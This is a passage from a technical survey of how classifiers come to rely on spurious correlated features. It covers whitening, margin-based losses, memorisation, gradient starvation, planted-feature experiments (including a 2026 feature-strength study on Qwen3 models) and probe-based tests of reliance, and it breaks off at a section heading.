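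In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result for ridge regression, which learns to predict a number by minimising squared error plus an L2 penalty. To measure reliance on the concept, they keep an input's concept features, swap in the task features of an unrelated input, and compute the covariance between the new prediction and the original label. For a photograph of a boat, this means replacing the boat with a truck, keeping the background, and checking whether the prediction still tends towards "boat".

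With no penalty and enough data, this covariance is zero on average. A moderate penalty makes it positive, and a very large one shrinks it again because all predictions shrink towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound rises with the largest eigenvalue of the concept features' covariance. They tested this on photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10 by partly whitening the backgrounds, which spread the background's variance more evenly over its directions. The model relied less on the background as they whitened it more.

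They also find that, under some conditions on the data and sample size, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the correlated concept. Tuning the penalty on held-out data with the same correlation will therefore select a model that uses the concept.

### Whitening

Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the representation onto the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix and divides each direction by its standard deviation. The resulting directions are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so every λ_k equals 1. The max-margin objective then becomes Σ v_k², which no longer favors large features.

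Standardisation, a more common step, rescales each coordinate to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. For example, if two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, so one direction still has 19 times the variance of the other.

Holstege and colleagues prove what whitening does in a simulated dataset. The task feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The concept feature is the concept plus noise of the same variance, all multiplied by a scale γ. There are also q coordinates of pure noise. Let q and the number of examples n grow together, with q/n fixed above 1, and write ρ = 2κ − 1. The weights of the whitened max-margin classifier, converted back to the original coordinates, tend to

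task: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

concept: ρσ² / (γ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)).

For σ² = 0.01, κ = 0.9 and γ = 5, the task weight tends to about 0.973 and the concept weight to about 0.004. Multiplied by its scale γ, the concept weight adds about 0.02 to a majority example's score. Doubling γ would halve the concept weight and leave this contribution unchanged.

These limits are the weights that least-squares regression on the two features would give with unlimited data, so the classifier still uses the concept where it helps predict the label. If σ² is 1, the task feature is much less precise, and the concept contributes 0.24 to the average majority score while the task feature contributes 0.40. Whitening removes the reliance caused by scale, but not that caused by an imprecise task feature.

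A second result is that the whitened max-margin classifier is exactly clean when there are fewer coordinates than examples and the task and concept features are free of noise.

Whitening can cause overfitting when the number of noise coordinates is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviations inflates them until the classifier can use noise to fit the labels. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the eigenvalues before whitening.

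They also tested whitening on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text, froze the encoder, and fitted an L2-regularised logistic regression to its final-layer representation. The fitting used no information about the concept. These were the effects on worst-group accuracy:

| Benchmark | Whitening compared with no preprocessing |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13.5 points higher |
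| CelebA | significantly higher |
| MultiNLI | no significant change |

On Waterbirds, whitening beat standardisation by 23.6 points, so standardisation did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Results with newer encoders were similar, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

To see why MultiNLI differed, the researchers measured the average variance of the directions each classifier used. Whitening moved the classifier towards directions of smaller variance on all three benchmarks but did not improve worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. They suggest that negation words may not be a simple, large-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

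The main limit of whitening is that it does not distinguish spurious features from task features, and the features with large variance are not always the spurious ones. If the task feature has the larger variance, whitening makes the correlated concept relatively easier for the classifier to use. Whitening also added little to several methods that already reweight or select the data, with Waterbirds the main exception.

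### Uniform margins

Whitening also changes how scores vary across training examples. For centred data, Σ v_k² is proportional to the average squared score. The whitened max-margin classifier must still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, but any score above 1 now adds to the sum it minimises. It therefore gives every example a score of exactly 1 if it can.

Puli and colleagues had already argued for the goal of equal scores. When the task feature equals the label, a clean classifier gives every example a score of the same magnitude, while using the concept raises majority scores and lowers minority ones. They prove that equal scores force a clean classifier when the data has fewer coordinates than examples. Equal scores impose one equation per example, so there are more equations than weights. The clean classifier solves them all, and random noise in the other coordinates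 rules out any other solution.

The logistic loss keeps falling as a score grows, so it does not favour equal scores. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that reach a minimum at a finite score and rise after it. One of these adds a penalty proportional to the squared score. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) had introduced this method as spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation*. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared score, the loss on each example is lowest at a score of about 1.18. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier on centred data, adding this penalty is equivalent to whitening the data and then fitting an L2-regularised logistic regression.

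Another of the losses multiplies the score s by 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)), a factor that shrinks as s grows, before applying the logistic loss. The minimum falls at a score of about 1.28T, where T is a temperature parameter. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the score at that point after multiplication by the factor.) In the paper's 300-coordinate simulation, with the correlation reversed at test time, this loss raised accuracy from below 40% to nearly 100%.

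Equal scores imply a clean classifier only if the task feature is equally strong in every data point. In the example with minority points at 2y, equal scores require w_m + B·w_p = 1 and 2w_m − B·w_p = 1, so the concept contributes 1/3 at every scale. Whitening therefore changes nothing at B = 10 and raises the concept's contribution from 0.01 to 0.33 at B = 0.1. The cause is geometric skew, which rescaling the features does not remove.

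Real images probably depart from the ideal case too, since a bird can fill one photograph and be half hidden in the next. Uniform margins may still be useful for such images, but they no longer guarantee a clean classifier.

### Extra dimensions and memorised examples

In the four-point dataset, where every task value is y, the max-margin classifier is clean at any concept scale, but adding noise coordinates can change that. Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and so many noise coordinates that the noise vectors of different examples are at right angles. The classifier can then memorise a single training example by adding weight along its noise vector.

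Suppose each noise vector has squared length 1,000. Raising one example's score by t then adds t²/1,000 to the squared length of the weight vector. Finding the shortest weight vector that fits all 1,000 examples gives these results:

| Concept size B | Task feature's contribution | Concept's contribution to a majority score | Score of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
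| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.74 | −0.58 |

A negative score is an error. Above B ≈ 1.2, the classifier fits every training example but gets every new minority example wrong, because it uses the concept to classify the majority and memorises the 50 exceptions by their noise. With 500 examples of each kind, the classifier would put no weight on the concept at any scale, because there would be too many exceptions for memorising them to be worthwhile.

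Sagawa and colleagues prove a harsher version in which the task feature is noisy as well. They compare two ways of fitting the training data:

- A classifier that uses the concept and ignores the task feature has to memorise only the minority examples. The squared length this requires grows with the number of minority examples.
- A classifier that uses the task feature and ignores the concept has to memorise every example whose task value is too noisy. These are a fixed share of all the examples, so the squared length grows with the size of the whole dataset.

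When the minority is small enough, the first way is shorter. The theorem assumes a nearly noise-free concept, at least 100 minority examples, and at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example. With enough noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is then at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise coordinates and equal weight on each group, that error can be below 1/4 on the same kind of data. Because the theorem assumes such an extreme imbalance, it proves that the failure can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

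Their experiments show the same pattern under milder imbalance. On Waterbirds, they took features from a fixed ResNet-18, passed them through 1 to 10,000 random projections, and fitted a logistic regression that gave each group equal weight. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 projections. Models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted all the training data exceeded 60%. On both datasets, the larger models had better average accuracy.

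In simulations, models with more dimensions did better on the worst group than smaller models when the groups were balanced, or when the concept signal was noisy enough compared with the task signal. Either condition makes the concept a less efficient way to fit the data.

This suggests discarding majority examples. Doing so changes the max-margin classifier, because a classifier that uses the task feature then has fewer noisy examples to memorise. Giving minority examples more weight in the loss, or copying them, does not change it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with equal group weights, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

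Memorisation does not require more coordinates than examples. For n examples, k of them in the minority, Puli and colleagues prove that the concept contributes more than the task feature when three conditions hold: k is less than about a tenth of n, the number of coordinates d exceeds a multiple of k·log(3n), and the concept scale exceeds a multiple of √(d/k). If k is small, d can meet the second condition and still be well below n. The theorem does not specify the multiples, so we cannot use it to check whether a particular classifier meets the conditions.

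Bombari and Mondelli study regression on random nonlinear features, with many more features than examples. They find that even without an added penalty, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty. Since a moderate penalty produces reliance on the concept, a very wide model can rely on it without explicit regularisation.

### How training can make a concept feature strong

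All these results take the representation as given. If the encoder also trains on the correlated data, that training affects how strong each feature becomes.

One mechanism is gradient starvation, a term *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s), where s is its score on the correct side. This factor is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.007 at a score of 5. Once a network can use the background to classify the majority of photographs with scores of about 5, those photographs contribute about 1/75 of their initial gradient, and the network learns little more about birds from them.

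Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight boundary could just separate the classes, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

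They define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and are weakly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both.

Spectral decoupling, the proposed remedy, keeps scores from growing so large that the gradient vanishes. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, which limited the accuracy achievable from digit shape alone to 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

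The network trained with the penalty still followed colour, but it had also learned shape and was less confident about colour. On coloured images with the digit removed, it scored 9.4%, the same as the network trained without the penalty, so both were still using colour. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Both tests favour the penalty, because the researchers tuned the digit experiment on the test distribution and the CelebA variant had four settings to tune.

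The starvation theorem is an incomplete account of encoders because it assumes a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training. It explains which existing features the network uses, but not how new ones form.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, drops that assumption. Each input is a list of d values, all −1 or +1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third value is the concept, which equals the label with probability κ, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together on fresh batches.

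Neither of the first two values predicts the label on its own, so a network that starts with small random weights gets only a weak push towards XOR. The concept predicts the label directly and gives a much stronger push. With learning rate η and initial weights of size θ, the proof divides training into three phases:

| Phase | Number of steps, up to a constant factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
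| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's concept weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | Concept weights grow exponentially until they decide almost every prediction |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Concept weights grow more slowly, and XOR weights barely grow |

In phase Ib, nothing suppresses XOR. Its weights can grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the initial push behind them is smaller by a factor of about √d. Suppression begins in phase II and resembles gradient starvation. Majority examples already have high scores, so they contribute little gradient, and there are too few minority examples to compensate. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Without the concept, a network could have learned XOR in about the same amount of training.

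The proof requires the minority share, 1 − κ, to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. Only phase II uses this condition. With a fixed minority share, the concept weights stop growing once the average majority score reaches about log(κ/(1 − κ)), or 2.2 at κ = 0.9. Minority examples still have large gradients at that point, and XOR can catch up.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long this takes in a simplified model of a single neuron. If the XOR weight is 0.01 when the concept weight levels off, their formula gives these times for XOR to overtake it, at a learning rate of 0.05:

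| κ | Steps until the XOR weight overtakes the concept weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 250 |
| 0.99 | about 1,200 |
| 0.999 | about 8,100 |

Their simulations of whole networks, with d = 100, support the general picture. With a large enough minority share, a network with 50 hidden neurons eventually classified both groups correctly. In a network with ten, some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, but the network kept the concept feature. Some neurons responded mainly to XOR and others mainly to the concept, so a new final layer could in principle use only the XOR neurons.

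## Experiments that plant two competing features

The proofs apply to idealised data and to networks simple enough to analyse. To see which feature a larger network uses, researchers build a dataset around two known features and test the classifier on examples where the two predict different labels. For example, they might train a classifier to separate Spanish code, labelled X, from English prose, labelled Y. Both the language and the kind of text predict the label perfectly. They then test it on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that labels Spanish prose X and English code Y is relying on language.

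Klein ran a minimal version with vectors of 256 numbers. Each vector was the sum of a label direction, a concept direction and random noise. He measured how much the concept moves a linear classifier's score. With the two directions at right angles, this measure rose from about 0 at κ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at κ = 0.9. He then kept κ at 0.5 and made the directions overlap, which raised the measure by 0.83 to 0.87 for standard classifiers while their accuracy hardly changed. Klein does not present these vectors as a model of real representations. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, logistic classifiers picked up much less of the overlap.

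### Predictivity and availability

Networks sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features, so the strength of the correlation alone cannot explain which feature a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, which for a two-valued concept is κ. Availability is how easily the model can extract and use the feature.

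Each example in their synthetic data starts as a task value and a concept value. Each value equals the label times a constant, plus Gaussian noise, and the constant sets the predictivity. Each value then multiplies its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Scaling up one of these directions, which they call amplification, makes that feature more available without changing its predictivity. They also passed a feature through layers of a random network, which a classifier would have to undo to recover the feature.

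The most accurate classifier for such data relies partly on the concept. In the main experiments, the task feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the noise in the two features had a correlation of 0.6. If the concept's predictivity is 0.85, the most accurate classifier gives the concept about 0.41 times as much weight as the task feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the concept minus that of the most accurate classifier. Their reliance score is +1 if decisions follow only the concept and −1 if they follow only the task feature.

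When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

The result for linear models seems to conflict with the tendency of max-margin and L2-regularised classifiers to rely more on large features. The likely explanation is that the classes overlap in these data. When classes overlap and the weights are not penalised, a single set of scores minimises the logistic loss, so enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight.

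Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. They find that linear networks have no bias towards available features, while ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and distance between class means. By this rule, a concept with a predictivity of 0.6 needs about five times the amplification of a task feature with a predictivity of 0.9 to dominate. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

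In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. One experiment trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the concept and task values. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive.

They then trained the same type of network on images sampled from Waterbirds, holding the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised that accuracy. The two background changes leave the background's correlation with the label intact, so they are good evidence that availability matters separately from predictivity.

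The comparison with an optimal classifier is less convincing for photographs, because that classifier is given the exact identity of the bird. A network has to infer it from pixels, and if that inference is imprecise, it makes sense for the network to rely more on the background. This objection does not apply to the amplification experiments, where a linear map can recover both values exactly.

Availability in a trained network is also hard to measure separately from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which attributes shortcuts to features with large eigenvalues, found that the measured availability of a concept rose as its correlation with the label increased.

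### Complexity and the amount of data

A feature may also be hard to learn because of the computation it requires. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) control this difficulty with parity functions. The parity of d values, each −1 or +1, is their product, so any smaller subset of the values is uninformative. Parity gets much harder for a network to learn as d increases. Qiu and colleagues compute the label from one set of input values and the concept from another, then choose how often the label and concept agree.

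One experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on fresh examples and measured how many epochs it took for the network's predictions to closely match the task function. Simpler correlated concepts delayed learning the most, but even a concept almost as complex as the task caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time increased sharply. When data were limited, slower learning also meant worse final performance.

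Part of their theory helps to explain the threshold. Suppose one part of the network has already learned to predict the label from the concept as well as possible. The gradient that teaches the rest of the network the task is then 4κ(1 − κ) times what it would be without the correlation:

| κ | Task gradient relative to uncorrelated data |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

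A simple concept also reaches this stage sooner, so the weaker gradient applies for more of the network's training. The lemma covers only the start of that stage, and Qiu and colleagues do not analyse all of training.

The networks retained the concept after learning the task. Some neurons responded mainly to the task values and others mainly to the concept values, and at high κ the concept neurons kept their weights. Suppose the task neurons add γ_m to the score in the direction of the label, and the concept neurons add γ_p in the direction of the concept. At κ = 0.9, the value of γ_p that minimises the loss is 2.2 when γ_m is zero. It falls only to 1.1 as γ_m grows without limit, which is the same value as the ceiling in the four-point dataset. (The paper gives this limit as zero, which does not follow from its loss formula.) At κ of about 0.6, the concept weights did shrink substantially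 after the network learned the task.

Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which a network can learn one term at a time because each term builds on the previous one. When both the task and the concept were staircases, the network learned them together instead of learning the concept first. This is a problem for methods that train a model briefly and treat its errors as the minority group. The overlap between the inferred and true minority groups, as a share of all examples in either, stayed below 0.5 throughout training on the staircase data but came close to 1 on the parity data.

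The amount of training data also affects which feature a network uses. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N examples. Suppose a task rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a concept rule but saves 0.25 bits of correction per example. The concept rule gives the shorter total description when N is below 8,000, and the task rule does when N is above 8,000.

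They tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to separate small digits from large ones. Colour was a simple concept correlated with the label. In some experiments, a strip of pixels at the edge of the image also carried one of many watermarks, which were highly predictive but took many examples to learn. To estimate the description length of the rule for each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and measured how quickly the networks learned. They then predicted the training-set size at which the feature a network mainly relied on would change. Predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations.

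With more data, the networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on digit shape, and they did so sooner when colour was less predictive. But in the watermark experiments, they shifted from digit shape to the watermarks once there was enough data. More data therefore helps when the unwanted feature is the simpler one, but can hurt when the unwanted feature is complex and more predictive than the task feature. The theory predicts a sudden switch, while the networks changed gradually and used both features during the transition.

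Extra data does not help if training fails to find the task feature. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) also used parities, with label noise controlling how predictive each feature was and the number of input bits controlling how available it was. One experiment combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one harder feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a Transformer and a plain feedforward network both fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but neither reliably learned to use the harder feature when it had ten or more bits. If the easy features had only two bits each, the failures began at 14 bits instead.

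With unlimited fresh examples, the feedforward network improved but the Transformer often did worse. Paren attributes this to the Transformer's strong bias towards simple functions, which hampers learning when no simple function predicts the label well. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularisation. In an easier task with just two competing features, both networks learned to use the better one once they had at least 80,000 examples. The Transformer's training time was increased in proportion to the data.

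### Feature strength in a language model

Hermann and colleagues controlled availability by building it into the data, whereas a study from August 2026 inferred it from the outcomes of many contests between features. The study used 37 two-valued features of text, including language, the presence of code, emotional tone, lying, harmful advice and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits). For 663 pairs of features, all four combinations of values could be built. Each pair gave two contests, because Spanish, for example, can go with code or with prose, so there were 1,326 contests in total.

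One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. The passages in both classes covered the same topics, so topic could not predict the label. The classifiers were based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. One was a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, averaged over the words of the passage. Another was the model itself, fine-tuned to answer X or Y.

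The study measures how strongly the classifier favours one feature over the other in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds it gives to one label over the other. In one example, the emotional passages in the training data contained lies and the unemotional ones were truthful. The classifier then labelled a truthful emotional passage "emotional" with log-odds of 10.4, or about 33,000 to 1, and an unemotional passage full of lies "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6. The average of these, 8.0, is the margin by which it favoured emotional tone over lying.

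Each feature then gets a single strength, and the predicted margin between two features is the difference between their strengths. This works like Elo ratings in chess. In another example from the study, first-person voice beat lying by 8.4. If lying has a strength of 0, emotional tone has 8.0 and first-person voice 8.4, so the predicted margin between the last two is 0.4 in favour of first-person voice, which is close to a tie. The study fits the strengths to the averages from all the contests, not to two pairs of passages as here.

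To test the strengths, the author left out one pair at a time, refitted them on the rest and predicted the missing result:

| Measure | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the predicted margin | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 96.5% of pairs | 92.4% of pairs |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation with strengths in four larger models | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |

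The larger models came from three families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Language and leetspeak, which affect a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a concern for anyone training a classifier to detect them.

For linear classifiers, strength closely tracked the mean activation difference, the distance that a feature moves the average activation vector. A short calculation shows why. Let a be the vector by which feature A shifts the average and b the vector for feature B. In training they occur together, so the class means differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised linear classifier points roughly in that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a test passage with A but not B lies on average at (a − b)/2. Its score is

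(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2.

The terms that mix a and b cancel, so the classifier follows the feature with the longer vector, whatever the angle between the two. If ‖a‖ = 3 and ‖b‖ = 2, the score is 2.5 and the classifier follows A. Large features therefore have an advantage in a real language model's activations, at least under strong regularisation.

Activation differences averaged over the passage predicted fine-tuning less well, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Differences at the final word of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.85. Fine-tuning was also sensitive to cues that barely change the average, such as a single inserted word. A ranking from linear classifiers is therefore only a rough guide to which features a fine-tuned model will use.

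Feature strength did not explain every fine-tuning result. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The author could not explain these reversals, which almost never occurred with linear classifiers. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave the same label to nearly every passage.

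AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and the author did not review their code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. The calculation above and the close agreement across models make the results for linear classifiers more credible than those for fine-tuning.

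### Naming the wanted feature

If the wanted feature is the weaker one, an obvious remedy is to name it in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. In the study, such instructions made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature in most pairings, including most of those in which that feature had been the weaker one. The model relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because its reliance on them had little room to increase.

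Naming hardly affected the linear classifier, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the passage's activations. Naming changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the passage. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, had a similarly uneven effect, moving the fine-tuned model by 3.7 on the log-odds scale and the linear classifier by 0.22. Only one of the 663 linear contests changed winner.

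On Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, fine-tuning gave more weight to all the safety-related features, with a large gain for harmfulness and smaller gains for the others. Naming the feature also worked well at this size, even for lying. Linear classifiers again responded less. When the training data contain a known correlation, fine-tuning with an explicit instruction therefore looks more promising than training a linear classifier on fixed activations.

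### Preference and error

When two features are perfectly correlated, the labels do not determine which one a classifier should learn. If all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, "Spanish or English" fits the labels as well as "code or prose", so a classifier that learns the language has not made a mistake. The 1,326 contests therefore measure which feature a classifier relies on, not how often it gets a task wrong. They also do not show that a classifier would ignore lying if some passages broke the correlation. In the experiments by Hermann, Qiu and their colleagues, some training examples do break it, so there is a right answer against which to judge the classifier.

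The August 2026 study took a step in this direction by adding counterexamples, which are passages that break the correlation and whose labels follow the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number, not on their share of the training data. This fits the memorisation argument, in which a classifier that relies on the concept must memorise each further exception, better than the statistical skew argument, in which the effect depends on the share.

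In another test, the author added one of the missing combinations to the training data, again labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth. For example, if the original data contained Spanish code and English prose, the author could add Spanish prose, labelled as prose, and test on English code. The addition shifted the classifier towards the intended feature for nearly every pair, and it handled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, which happened mostly when the intended feature was safety-related, such as lying. When the competing feature was leetspeak, the extra passages made almost no difference.

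## Tests of whether a trained classifier uses the concept

In the experiments with planted features, researchers could tell which feature a network used because they had built the data themselves. With an existing classifier and ordinary data, they have to test for reliance in other ways. The least demanding test needs only concept labels. Others need minority examples, edited inputs or access to the classifier's gradients, and a few also try to find the concept.

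### Concept-probe accuracy

The usual first step is to train a concept probe on the representation that the main-task classifier receives. Ravichander and colleagues showed in their tense experiments that a high probe score does not mean the classifier uses the concept. They also ran a stricter version with artificial strings. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the label depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the label.

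A probe still detected c in the trained network's representation well above chance. When the researchers shrank the representation, task accuracy stayed about the same but c became harder to decode. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information that it doesn't need for the task.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a network keeps its task accuracy while training suppresses a property, it does not need that property. A fall in accuracy is ambiguous. Amnesic probing deletes the concept and looks for such a fall, but it can wrongly indicate that the classifier uses the concept, because the deletion may also damage task features.

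A powerful probe can also score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language encoder. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

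| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly arbitrary labels. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify.

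Selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe's accuracy on the control task was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. Control tasks also need units that recur, as words do. The photographs in a test set are all new, so no probe could predict random labels for them.

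*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. Selectivity is a reasonable check on whether the representation encodes a property. But its calculation doesn't involve the main-task classifier, so even high selectivity can't show that the classifier uses the property.

Probe scores are also hard to interpret when the concept and the label are correlated. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on MultiNLI sentences without negation words, then trained a probe for negation on its representation. They varied κ, the share of the probe's training examples in which the concept and label agree. The probe scored about 50% at κ = 0.5, and its score rose with κ because it was predicting negation from the task features. At κ = 0.9, a probe can reach 90% accuracy on the concept using only a perfect task feature.

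A probe score equal to κ doesn't show that the concept feature is gone. Suppose the representation is a single number, z_m + 0.5z_p, where z_p is the concept feature and z_m is the correlated one. Each is −1 or +1, and they agree in 90% of examples, so κ is 90%. The number is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, and its sign always matches z_m. A logistic-regression probe for the concept puts its threshold at zero, so it is right only when the two features agree, and it scores 90%, the same as it would on z_m alone. But changing the concept still moves the number by 1, so any classifier that takes this number as its score relies on the concept.

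Balancing the probe's data does not solve the problem. At κ = 0.5 the same probe is 50% accurate, as if the concept were absent, although a more flexible probe could read the concept from the four values without error. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a linear probe is equally accurate on a representation with the concept feature and one without it.

### Group accuracy and the spuriousness score

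A more relevant test is whether the main-task classifier does worse on the minority groups. This requires concept labels on the test set and enough minority examples to measure accuracy.

Low minority accuracy can also have other causes. A waterbird photographed against land may be partly hidden by grass, for example, and a sentence with "never" in it may take more care to interpret. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the classifier with a clean one. Their spuriousness score is

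|1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|,

where Acc is the accuracy of the classifier under test and Acc* is that of the clean classifier. If the first gets 60% of minority examples right and the second gets 80%, the score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. If both get 60%, the score is 0, and the minority examples are simply hard.

The clean reference is trained only on examples with one value of the concept. For MultiNLI, these are the sentences without negation words. For a set of tweets where the concept is the author's gender, they are the tweets by women. The concept never varies in such data, so it cannot help predict the label.

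However, this does not guarantee a clean classifier. A concept feature that never varies in training acts like a second constant term. Suppose it equals 1 in all the reference's training examples, and the best fit adds 1 to every score because one label is more common. Gradient descent from zero weights will raise the concept's weight and the constant b equally, to 0.5 each. On examples where the concept feature is −1, the two cancel, so every score is 1 lower than it would be if the feature were 1. Balancing the labels makes this less likely.

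The reference may also be a poor classifier, because it trains on less data and that data lacks a value of the concept found in one of the two minority groups. If its accuracy on the minority is 65% instead of 80%, the tested classifier's score falls from 0.25 to 0.08, even though the tested classifier has not changed.

The score uses an absolute value, so a classifier that gets every minority example right also scores 0.25 against a reference accuracy of 80%. It may be using the concept against the direction of the correlation, or it may just be more accurate than the reference. Comparing the two accuracies is safer than relying on the score alone.

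Even with a perfect reference, the score detects only reliance that changes predicted labels. For example, a partly trained classifier on the four-point dataset scores 0 although it uses the concept. A classifier that scores 0 may therefore still rely on the concept in a way that would cause errors on weaker examples.

### Editing the concept in the input

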